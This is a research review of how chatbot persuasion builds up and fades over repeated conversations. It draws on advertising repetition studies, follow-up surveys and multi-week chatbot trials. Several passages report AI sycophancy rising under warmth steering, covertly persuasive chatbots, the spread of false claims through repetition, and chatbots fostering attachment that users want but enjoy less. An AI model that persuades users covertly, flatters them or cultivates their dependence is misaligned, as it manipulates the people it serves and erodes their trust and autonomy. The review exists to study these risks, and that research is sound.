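On each of the curves below, one conversation moves opinion by 2 points, and nothing fades between conversations.

| Curve | Total effect, f(n) | Added by the 2nd | Added by the 5th | Added by the 20th | Total after 20 |
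|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gains | 2n | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Diminishing gains | 10 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 9.9 |
| S-shape | 20n² / (9 + n²) | 4.2 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 19.6 |
| Rise and fall | 2n(20 − n) / 19 | 1.8 | 1.2 | −2 | 0 |

In the diminishing-gains case, each conversation adds 80% as much as the previous one, so the total never exceeds 10 points. In the rise-and-fall case, support peaks after ten conversations, then falls with each further one. A single-exposure test would measure the same 2-point gain in all four cases, although the total after 20 conversations ranges from 0 to 40 points.

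Marketers call it wear-in when each exposure adds more than the one before, and wear-out when each adds less. The S-shaped curve has both. It is an example of the Hill function, which biochemists first used to describe how hemoglobin takes up oxygen:

f(n) = M × nʰ / (Kʰ + nʰ)

M is the largest effect that repetition can produce, K is the number of exposures that produces half of it, and h determines how sharply the curve bends. In the table, M is 20, K is 3 and h is 2. If h were much larger, K would act as a threshold, with almost no effect until the number of exposures came close to it. When h is 1 or less, there is no wear-in, and each exposure adds less than the one before.

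Researchers learn little about how the effect changes with repetition by adding only one more exposure to an experiment. Suppose they already know that one conversation raises ratings by 2 points and want to know whether gains are constant or diminishing. After two conversations, the total would be 4 points if gains are constant and 3.6 if each gain is 80% of the previous one. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25, detecting that difference takes about 61,000 people per arm. After ten conversations, the totals would be 20 and 8.9, and 80 people per arm would be enough.

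### Familiarity and tedium

People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even without being given a reason to, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Zajonc (1968), in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, had 72 people read supposedly Turkish words aloud from cards. Each person saw some words once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, then guessed whether each word meant something good or bad. The more often people had seen a word, the more positive they guessed its meaning to be. The ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two added about as much as going from ten to twenty. The sound of particular words can't explain the result, because different people saw the same word at different frequencies.

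This experiment can't show how people respond to a repeated argument, because unfamiliar words contain no claim to dispute. A similar experiment with ordinary English words found no such effect, probably because people had already encountered them thousands of times and ten more encounters added little. Mere exposure may therefore help an obscure policy more than a famous politician.

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that repetition has two opposing effects. Something new becomes more pleasant as its strangeness wears off, but it also becomes tedious. If familiarity grows quickly and then levels off while tedium keeps building, liking will rise and then fall.

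*Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion* (Cacioppo and Petty, 1979) tested repetition with real arguments. Students heard a recorded case for increasing university funding one, three or five times in a row. Moderate repetition increased their agreement, but further repetition reduced it. In one of the two experiments, 193 students also wrote down what they had thought while listening. With more repetition, counterarguments became less common and then more common, while irrelevant thoughts kept increasing. Students' agreement was unrelated to how many of the message's arguments they could remember. The pattern was the same whether the recording said tuition would not rise or would rise by $70 a quarter.

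*What Happens When Messages Are Repeated*, a summary of that experiment, attributes the decline to boredom or to reactance (resistance to a message that seems to threaten one's freedom). Boredom probably set in sooner than it would have with a week between repetitions.

Psychologists disagree about why moderate repetition helps. Cacioppo and Petty thought it gave students more opportunity to appreciate good arguments. Claypool and colleagues (2004) contrast this with experiments by Garcia-Marques and Mackie, in which people examined repeated messages less analytically than new ones. Repetition should mainly help strong arguments if Cacioppo and Petty are right, but it could also help weak ones if people stop checking messages they have seen before.

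Repetition also affects whether people believe factual claims. In a typical experiment on the illusory truth effect, people read a list of plausible statements, some of them false, and later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer. The usual explanation is that a statement takes less effort to process the second time, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. The effect tends to be strongest when the wording is identical. A chatbot that mentioned the same false figure in several conversations could therefore make it more believable without arguing for it.

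### Where the effect of an advertisement peaks

*Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis by Schmidt and Eisend, estimates that attitudes in experiments peak at about ten exposures. Recall increases linearly and doesn't level off before the eighth exposure. Because recall and attitudes follow different curves, an advertiser who measures only recall could keep repeating an advertisement after it has stopped improving attitudes.

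In a later study, Burton, Gollins and colleagues put the best number of exposures above ten, whereas the students in 1979 had already become less favorable by the fifth hearing. According to WARC, a marketing publication, the researchers attribute the change partly to the amount of media that people now encounter. The best number probably depends on the message and on how closely the repetitions are spaced, so none of these figures can serve as a general limit.

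### Randomizing how often people see an advertisement

Estimating the response curve from a company's records, by comparing people who had two exposures with people who had ten, would be much cheaper but can mislead, because people partly choose how many exposures they get. Suppose half of an assistant's users gain 1 point of support from every conversation about free buses and go on to have ten. The other half find the subject tiresome, gain nothing and stop after two. In the records, support will be unchanged among people with two conversations and 10 points higher among people with ten, which looks like a threshold even though no individual's response has one.

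Selection can also make later exposures look weaker than they are. Sahni (2011) points out in *Effect of Temporal Spacing between Advertising Exposures* that the people most responsive to an advertisement may act on it after seeing it a few times and stop browsing, so those who see it many times would be less responsive than average.

Sahni ran 11 experiments with 211,135 users of an Indian website for finding restaurants. The site randomly chose whether to include banners for a particular restaurant in each visit. In visits with banners, each page had its own random chance of showing one, so someone who looked at five pages could see the banner zero to five times.

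Assigning users to the banners raised the share who looked up the restaurant's phone number from 0.23% to 0.34%. Additional banners in the same visit made people more likely to open the restaurant's page, but with diminishing gains. Sahni estimates that five banners on a second visit had three times as much effect on people who had seen none on their first visit as on people who had seen five. The estimates for repeated exposure depend on adjusting for the number of pages people viewed, which the banners might have changed.

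Spreading the banners out seemed to help. Among people who saw more than two banners on their second visit, 4.4% opened the restaurant's page on their third visit if the first two visits were more than a week apart, compared with 2.5% if they were closer together. Users chose when to return, so this difference could partly reflect differences between the users themselves. But when Sahni adjusted for the timing of visits and the number of banners, the second visit's banners still worked better after a longer gap, at least up to 15 days.

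Sahni explains this with a model from memory research. An advertisement leaves a memory whose strength falls with age:

strength = age⁻ᵈ

The decay rate, d, depends on how well the person already remembers earlier advertisements when the new one appears:

d = b + c × existing memory strength

An advertisement therefore fades faster if it arrives while the previous one is still fresh. For example, with b = 0.3 and c = 0.5, if someone sees two advertisements one day apart and picks a restaurant ten days after the second, their combined strength at that point is 0.65. If the advertisements are five days apart, it is 0.69, even though the first one is older by then. Traditional models can't produce this result because they assume that every exposure fades at the same rate, so moving one closer to the decision always increases the combined strength.

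Most of the banners showed little more than a restaurant's name to people already looking for food, so Sahni's results are good evidence about reminders but weaker evidence about attempts to change someone's mind.

### Hundreds of political advertisements

Field experiments on political advertising often find effects close to zero. Critics reply that these experiments show people too little advertising, and the pollster Mark Mellman has compared them to giving people one potato chip and then checking their health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied a much larger amount. Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million over the eight months before the 2020 US presidential election on advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It withheld the advertisements from a random control group.

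Facebook could identify 60% of the treatment group, and the campaign's ads appeared on these people's screens an average of 754 times per person, or about three times a day. The campaign changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

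These averages include the 40% of people Facebook couldn't identify. Dividing by 0.6 gives an effect of about 0.7 points on the Biden leaners who received the ads, or roughly one additional voter for every 110,000 impressions. Acronym wanted to change whom people voted for, but the researchers could observe only turnout.

An impression is also much briefer than a conversation. Only 53% of the videos played for at least two seconds. At two seconds each, 754 impressions would add up to about 25 minutes, less than three of the nine-minute conversations in chatbot experiments. And because the study compares people who received the whole campaign with people who received none of it, it can't show how the effect changed with each additional exposure. The same small total effect could have come from hundreds of tiny, equal gains or entirely from a few early exposures.

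In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which Meta removed all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the election. People in the Facebook control group saw political advertisements an average of 23 times a week. The median was 9, and the most exposed 1% saw them at least 175 times.

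Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of Trump. The confidence intervals for opinions of Trump exclude effects larger than 0.024 SD, which is less than the 0.034 SD that Velez and colleagues found for eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot. Even so, Allcott and colleagues can't rule out that the advertisements were worth buying, because their results are compatible with as many as 30 net votes per $1,000. An earlier study of television advertising implies about six.

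The strongest partisans saw the most political advertisements and undecided voters saw relatively few, so comparing heavy and light viewers directly would have been misleading. The researchers instead used earlier data to predict who would see many advertisements, then compared the treatment and control groups among those people. Even in this group, removing the advertisements had no significant effect on any main outcome except engagement with political content on the platform.

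Only 26% of the presidential ad impressions were meant to persuade, while 46% were requests for donations, and most reached people who already supported the party behind them. There was also little exact repetition, since the average user's 132 impressions during the study came from 72 different advertisements. The experiment removed only the advertisements at the end of a long campaign. If each additional exposure adds less than the one before, the removed exposures added the least, and earlier ones may have had a larger effect.

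### When the message can change

A chatbot can present a new argument each time, which should delay tedium. Advertisers rotate versions of an advertisement for the same reason. But new wording also weakens the illusory truth effect, and a chatbot may quickly run out of good arguments for a policy such as free buses. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, the AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims in a single conversation. A person's second conversation could therefore be much further along the response curve than their second advertisement.

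A chatbot, unlike a recording, can also answer objections. The students who heard a recording five times thought of more counterarguments than those who heard it three times. A chatbot that answered such counterarguments well might keep agreement rising past the point where the students' agreement fell, but only if people voiced their doubts instead of changing the subject.

However, repetition also makes it easier to notice that an assistant is trying to persuade. People expect an advertisement to sell them something, but they expect an assistant to help with whatever they asked about. Someone who realizes that their assistant has praised free buses in five conversations about other things may reject the argument, doubt the assistant's advice on unrelated subjects or stop using it. Someone who keeps returning to debate free buses has less reason to feel deceived and may tolerate far more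 repetition.

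## How effects fade and whether they accumulate

The response curves above don't account for fading between conversations. Much of a change in opinion fades over time, so an assistant that returns to a subject may partly be restoring an effect that has faded.

### How long one conversation lasts

One of the first follow-up studies, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), had GPT-4 Turbo argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed, using evidence tailored to that person. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

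In June 2026, the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in this study. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a mistake in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers posted corrected data in September and still report a reduction in belief of about 20% that remained after two months. Only the first of their two experiments, which has 748 people in the corrected data, included follow-ups. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the study's results in two independent experiments. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes another study that found a lasting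 reduction.

Effects on policy opinions seem to fade faster. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, participants were surveyed again one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In a round of conversations covering ten issues, 36% of the immediate effect remained, and in a round covering hundreds, 42% remained. Chen and colleagues' chatbot kept a larger share of its effect on immigration attitudes, about 57% after five weeks. Sevi and Mekik's *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It* found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced 1,293 adults' confidence in their political beliefs by about 4 percentage points, and that the effect persisted 10 to 21 days later.

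The longest follow-up is from the contest between AI and human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. Human persuasion didn't necessarily fade faster, because the confidence interval for its remaining effect extends to 1.9 points, about a quarter of the original effect.

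The researchers also gave participants in the charity experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people donated this time. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so at most about a third of it remained. But this was a new decision, and some people may have felt they had already given.

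The effects of televised campaign advertising can fade much faster than those of any of these conversations. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomized when and how heavily a governor's reelection campaign advertised in different parts of Texas. Daily polls showed a strong effect on voting preferences that largely disappeared within about a week. The effects of a conversation might last longer because people have to think about the arguments in order to reply. Sheen (2025) makes this case in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, drawing on a psychological theory that people hold on to opinions longer when they have put effort into forming them. However, viewers of a campaign advertisement may see the other side's advertisements the next day, while someone who has discussed an obscure policy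 with a chatbot may hear nothing more about it for months.

Based on the theory, Hackenburg and colleagues also suspected that the AI's effect would fade faster than that of the human persuaders, because the AI's long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think of objections. They found no sign that it faded faster.

### What follow-up surveys can get wrong

Some participants never answer the follow-up. About 16% dropped out of the experiment on Harris and Trump in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). About 31% dropped out in the 10-month follow-up. Researchers check whether more people dropped out of one group than the other, but the estimate can be wrong even when dropout is equal. Suppose a conversation raises support for free buses by 10 points. Half the residents are interested in transport and keep the whole change,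 while the other half lose it, so the true average is now 5 points. If 80% of the interested residents and 40% of the others answer the follow-up, in both the treatment and control groups, the measured effect will be 6.7 points.

Researchers can test how much dropout matters by making a pessimistic assumption about the people who left. When Lin and colleagues assumed that everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original opinion, their estimate of the share of the effect that remained fell from 34% to 25%.

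Participants may also remember their earlier answers. Someone who rated free buses 60 after a conversation may give the same rating a month later to be consistent, even if the arguments no longer convince them. A control group doesn't correct for this, because its members remember ratings that no chatbot had influenced. If the first rating was partly due to politeness, that part of the effect will appear to last too. This matters more after ten days than after ten months, when few people will remember their rating.

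Random error in people's answers can also look like persistence. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on support for Harris or Trump remained after a month. Lin and colleagues calculated this by fitting an equation to each person's three ratings:

change by follow-up = constant + p × immediate change + c × first rating

The researchers interpreted p, which was 0.34, to mean that 34% of the immediate change lasted. They used this method because directly comparing the groups has little statistical power once an effect has shrunk. In their simulations, the immediate effect was statistically significant in 83% of scenarios, but a direct comparison at follow-up was significant in only 41%.

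However, the simulations assume that the first two ratings contain no random error. Suppose nobody's opinion changes, the first two ratings correlate at 0.95, and each correlates at 0.7 with a rating a month later. Someone who clicks slightly too low the first time will tend to give higher ratings both minutes and a month later, so the two changes will be related. The equation would then give a p of 0.7 ÷ 1.95, or 0.36, even though there was no effect to persist.

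Comparing the randomized groups avoids this problem and shows that 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, though the remainder was not significantly different from zero. The results for voting intentions show how imprecise such estimates are. The effect on the share of people intending to vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points immediately and 3.0 at follow-up, while the effect on the share intending to vote for Trump fell from 2.2 points to 0.04. It is unlikely that one effect lasted almost in full while the other disappeared.

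Finally, events between the two surveys can change people's opinions. If bus fares double, both groups may become more favorable to free buses. Comparing the two groups would still give a fair estimate of the conversation's effect, but comparing people's new ratings with their old ones would not.

What people hear afterwards can also change how much of an effect remains a month later. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot strengthened people's belief in conspiracy theories, but later corrections reversed the effect. Vargiu and Nai point out that real political settings are full of competing messages.

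### Adding up repeated conversations

Advertisers use a simple model, called adstock, to estimate how effects build up when people see new advertisements before the effects of earlier ones have disappeared:

S(t) = b·x(t) + r·S(t−1)

- t is the number of the period, such as the third month.
- S(t) is the total effect in period t, right after that period's exposures.
- x(t) is the number of exposures in period t.
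- b is the immediate effect of one exposure.
- r is the carry-over, the share of the effect that survives from one period to the next. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a chatbot argues for free buses once a month, each conversation adds 10 points, and 40% of the effect survives each month, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025. By the second conversation, 4 of the first 10 points remain, and the new conversation adds 10 more, for a total of 14. The total reaches 15.6 after the third conversation and 16.2 after the fourth.

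The total levels off when the amount lost each month equals the amount gained. At that point S(t) and S(t−1) are the same, so S = b + r·S, which gives

S = b / (1 − r).

With b = 10 and r = 0.4, the total right after each conversation levels off at 16.7 points, about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. It then falls to 6.7 points just before the next conversation.

The 10-month follow-up gives a very different answer. If the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a constant rate over ten months, then

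r = (1.9 / 12.9)^(1/10) ≈ 0.83.

About 83% of the effect would carry over from each month to the next, and the combined effect of monthly conversations would level off at 5.7 times the effect of one. Based on the confidence interval for the remaining 1.9 points, the monthly carryover would range from roughly 71% to 87%, and the combined effect would level off at 3.4 to 7.8 times the effect of one conversation.

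The share of an effect that carries over also depends on the time between conversations. If 40% of an effect survives a month and it fades at a constant rate, about 81% survives a week. The combined effect of weekly conversations would then level off at about five times the effect of one, provided each still added 10 points.

### Fast fading, then slow

Neither monthly rate fits both the one-month and ten-month results. If only 40% of the 12.9 points survived each month, about a thousandth of a point would be left after ten months, far less than the 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found. If 83% survived each month, the effects measured after one month should have been about twice as large. The most likely explanation is that most of the effect fades in the first few weeks and the rest fades slowly.

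Many curves have this shape. In the table, the "two-part" curve assumes that 55% of the effect disappears within a month and the rest shrinks by 10.5% a month. The "power" curve assumes that the share of the effect left after m months is 0.4 / m^0.43, which resembles the way memories fade in Sahni's model of restaurant advertisements. The last two columns show the total effect of monthly conversations as a multiple of one conversation's effect, assuming every conversation adds the same amount.

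| Curve | Left after 1 month | Left after 10 months | Total after 12 conversations | Total after 120 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 40% a month | 40% | 0.01% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Constant, 83% a month | 83% | 15% | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Two-part | 40% | 15% | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Power | 40% | 15% | 3.3 | 11 |

The two-part and power curves fit both follow-ups equally well and give similar totals after a year. After ten years, the power curve's total is more than twice the two-part curve's, and it keeps rising because old effects never fully fade. Researchers could not determine which of these curves was right even with precise measurements at one month and ten months.

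The evidence that effects fade quickly and then slowly is also indirect, because the measurements come from different experiments. The one-month follow-up measured the effects of conversations with GPT-4o, while the 10-month follow-up covered several models, most of them newer, and a different set of issues. Perhaps the newer models' effects fade slowly from the start. Retention also varies considerably over similar periods, with different studies finding 36% and 57% after about a month.

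To learn how persuasion fades over time, researchers need to measure the effect of the same conversations several times. Sheen had GPT-3.5 argue for legalizing the sale of kidneys and asked participants for their views immediately, then after one, seven and eighteen weeks. The overall change was still detectable at eighteen weeks, though only 350 of the original 632 people answered then. At seven weeks, only one of the four kinds of argument, telling a story, still had a detectable effect. But the 449 people remaining at that point were split across five groups of about 90, so the other arguments may have kept a modest effect that the study was too small to detect.

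### Does the second conversation add as much as the first?

All of these totals assume that every conversation adds as much as the first, an assumption the follow-up studies don't test. With a carry-over of 83% and 10 points per conversation, the model predicts a total effect of 57 points. If average support for free buses started at 50, it would reach 107, above the scale's maximum of 100. The gains would have to shrink well before then, even if people never tired of the subject.

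The second conversation might also remind people of the first without persuading them any further. In the example with 40% carry-over, support would rise by 10 points, fall to 4 points above its starting level, then return to 10 after the next conversation. Monthly conversations would keep restoring the effect but never raise it above 10 points.

Repetition could also change how quickly the effect fades. Sheen lists repeated exposure among the things that make attitude changes last longer. If a second conversation helped people remember the arguments for longer, the carry-over would rise, and the model would underestimate the total. The time between conversations may also matter, as spacing seemed to for the restaurant advertisements Sahni studied.

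Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Measuring the total effect right after a second conversation would help show which happens. In the example, the total would be 14 points if the second conversation added as much as the first, and 10 if it only restored what people had lost.

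## Experiments in which people return to the same chatbot

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 had people talk with the same chatbot over days or weeks. Most tracked how people felt about the chatbot, such as whether they felt close to it or would take its advice, but few tracked their views on other subjects.

### Several weeks on one subject

In Talk2AI, an Italian study from the spring of 2025, 770 people each had four weekly conversations about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. Each person kept the same subject and model throughout, with the model being GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a Mistral model. After every conversation, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal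 issues* that convictions stayed largely stable. Ratings typically moved by about 10 points out of 100 from week to week, and people who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so. They were more willing to say that a conversation had changed their views.

The conversations may have had an effect even though participants' convictions stayed stable. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so there was no control group, and other events during those weeks could have hidden a change that the chatbots caused. Participants also gave their first rating after the first conversation, so the baseline already included any change that conversation caused.

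In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, keep replies to about 100 words and never let the person change the subject. They did not tell the models to argue for a particular position, so a climate activist and a climate skeptic would both have had their reasoning criticized, which could push their opinions in opposite directions. The website also suggested ways for participants to challenge the chatbot. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 finished all four conversations, and they may have been unusually patient or fond of chatbots.

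People who trusted language models more also reported changing their opinions more. This is the main basis for the claim in the study's title that only susceptible people can be persuaded. But someone who trusts chatbots may be quicker to credit one with changing their mind. To find out whether trusting people are easier to persuade, researchers would have to compare them with equally trusting people who had no such conversation.

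A smaller trial in Hong Kong did have both a persuasive aim and a control group. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) recruited 177 adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About half took five weekly lessons and discussed each with a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counseling method that helps people talk through their mixed feelings. The others received weekly links to government websites. The program had no detectable effect on vaccine hesitancy, its main target. But right after it ended, its participants said they were readier to be vaccinated (by 0.52 SD) and trusted the government's vaccine information more (by 0.54 SD).

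With about 90 people per arm and no adjustment for earlier answers, the trial had a minimum detectable effect of about 0.42 SD. It could easily have missed a useful reduction in hesitancy. The researchers also removed what they call the "30% top outliers," which makes the positive results harder to trust. Because the chatbot came with lessons, its own effect is unknown.

### How much friendliness people want

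Studies of companionship have used larger samples and more conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. The chatbot's manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and joking, and at the warm extreme it claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own.

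Instructions such as "be fairly friendly" are an imprecise way to control this, so the researchers changed the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained another list of the same length, called a steering vector, on thousands of examples that paired a warm reply with a distant one. Adding the vector to the activations makes the warm reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the distant one more likely:

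new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

When λ is 1, the model receives the whole vector. At 0.5 it receives half, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 the vector is subtracted. λ can take any value, so the strength of the steering can be adjusted continuously. In a preliminary test with 297 people, the chatbot seemed linearly more relationship-seeking as λ rose. Steering was also hard for users to undo. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its style partway through a conversation, its behavior moved by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models that had only been given instructions.

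Steering the model to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users and flatter them. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of people's apparent response to warmth may therefore be a response to being agreed with.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with one of five versions of the model (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. But appeal and attachment both peaked at λ = 0.5 rather than at λ = 1, the most relationship-seeking version. Because the trial tested only five versions, the true peak could be some distance from 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was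 about as relationship-seeking as their model at λ = 0.28, so a typical commercial chatbot may not be far from that peak.

In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. People had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. They rated the warm and cold versions almost equally helpful throughout.

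Attachment showed a different pattern. At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, so it may reflect the approaching loss of the chatbot more than a steadily growing bond. Feeling understood by the chatbot, which might be expected to grow with attachment, fell by 1.7 points a week.

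Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to the separation of "liking" and "wanting" in addiction research, in which people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. They classified 23% of participants as liking the chatbot less over the month while becoming sadder to leave it. They estimate that the warm versions had one more person with this pattern for every 23 users than the cold versions did. The classification depends on the direction of each trend, so it includes people whose feelings changed only slightly.

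Another 1,506 people had one session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Among people who talked with the chatbot for a month, the warm versions raised interest in future AI companionship by 5.8 points more than the cold versions did. Among those who had one session, the difference was 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Repeated conversations may explain the larger difference, but so may the timing of the surveys, because the month-long group answered at the end of their conversations and the one-session group had not spoken to the chatbot for weeks. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to one session or many.

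### Familiarity with and without memory

If people grow closer to a chatbot over time, one reason may be that it remembers them. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, a second group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's received no personal information.

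Closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups. Without personalization, the average rating rose from about 3.9 on the first day to 4.5 on the fifth. People also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, described their conversations as more intimate, and became more willing to take its advice. The researchers conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalization for most of these perceptions.

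The study was designed to detect differences between groups of at least 0.30 SD, so it could have missed smaller benefits of memory. A difference of 0.30 SD is nearly as large as the effect that Velez and colleagues' open conversation about basic income had on opinion. The estimates for closeness are fairly precise. The average difference between the memory group and the group without personalization was 0.03 points (confidence interval about −0.23 to 0.28). The upper end of that interval is less than half of the 0.6-point rise over five days.

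Personalization did make a difference to a few outcomes:

- **Willingness to take advice.** Both personalized groups were less willing than the third group to take the chatbot's advice on the first day. The questionnaire group then caught up faster.
- **Disclosure.** People in the memory group revealed personal details at a faster-growing rate, although they did not rate their conversations as more intimate.
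- **Accepting suggestions.** In a final task about unusual uses for a household object, the memory group accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions, but not more of its impossible ones.
- **Turning to people.** After the study, the questionnaire group was more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the group without personalization.

The first of these can't be an effect of memory, because on the first day the chatbot had nothing to remember. But it already had instructions to personalize its replies, and these may have made its advice less welcome. The results on disclosure and suggestions came from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for the number of tests, so they need replication.

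The evidence that repetition caused the changes shared by all three groups is weaker than the evidence on personalization, because the researchers randomized the kind of personalization but everyone who stayed in the study had five conversations. The subject also changed each day, and people answered the same questions repeatedly. Conversations might have become more intimate partly because later subjects, such as personal boundaries, invited more disclosure.

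People can come to feel closer to a chatbot even when it has no memory of their earlier conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans took part in a three-week trial. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest had none. Although the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, people felt slightly more understood over time by both the sycophantic and neutral versions. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among users of the neutral version. But this difference appeared early and then persisted, so there is little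 sign that it grew with each conversation.

These results conflict with those of Kirk and colleagues, whose participants felt less understood as the weeks went by. Their trial used a different model, lasted longer and scheduled conversations more often, and half of its participants discussed politics instead of their personal lives. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. The evidence so far doesn't show that people always feel closer to a chatbot the more they use it.

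### From trust to persuasion

Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, says that influence accumulates over time and that an AI system could use its rapport with someone to persuade them. Rapport could lead people to take problems to a chatbot rather than to a friend, which would give it more chances to argue for something. It could also lead them to reveal more about their lives, which would give the chatbot more material for personalized arguments. Both could increase its influence even if each conversation were no more persuasive than before. People who trust the chatbot may also check its claims less carefully.

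But none of these studies has shown that closeness makes people easier to persuade. Taking requested advice about a difficult friend is different from changing your mind about free buses because a chatbot brought them up. The chatbots in the two advice studies did not promote a cause, and the researchers did not measure opinions on one. Ibrahim and colleagues' challenging version came closest because it offered counterarguments, but it questioned whatever the person thought.

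Kirk and colleagues have collected data on how chatbots influence people, but are saving the analysis for a separate paper. Half of their participants debated British policies with a chatbot that always argued in favor, and rated their support before and after each debate. Once a week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. Because the researchers randomized the chatbot's warmth and memory, they can test whether either one makes people easier to persuade. It will be harder to tell whether repeated arguments have a cumulative effect, because participants chose from 25 policies and did not have to debate the same one twice, and everyone in the month-long trial had the same schedule of conversations.

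### Persuasion and repetition in one experiment

To measure how persuasion accumulates, researchers would have to randomize both whether the chatbot tries to persuade and how many conversations each person has with it. Suppose they ran this experiment with free buses as the topic and found the following levels of support at the end.

| | One conversation | Ten conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot discusses travel without taking a side | 50 | 52 |
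| Chatbot argues for free buses | 56 | 65 |

One persuasive conversation raises support by 6 points and ten raise it by 13, so the nine additional conversations add 7 points. A study with only the bottom row would put their effect at 9 points, but 2 of those points would have come from talking about travel so often. A study with only the right-hand column would find the 13-point total but wouldn't show whether most of it came from the first conversation.

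Single-exposure tests provide the data for the left-hand column. The vaccine trial and the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues come closer to providing data for the right-hand column. Combining columns from different studies would mix the effect of repetition with the effects of differences in models, topics and participants.

None of the trials described here randomized the number of persuasive conversations. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews other trials that lasted from three to 12 weeks, and it doesn't describe any that randomized this number either. Those trials mostly studied loneliness, intimacy, dependence and how human a chatbot seems. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people who must talk to a chatbot on a schedule, and know that researchers will read the conversations, may behave differently from ordinary users.

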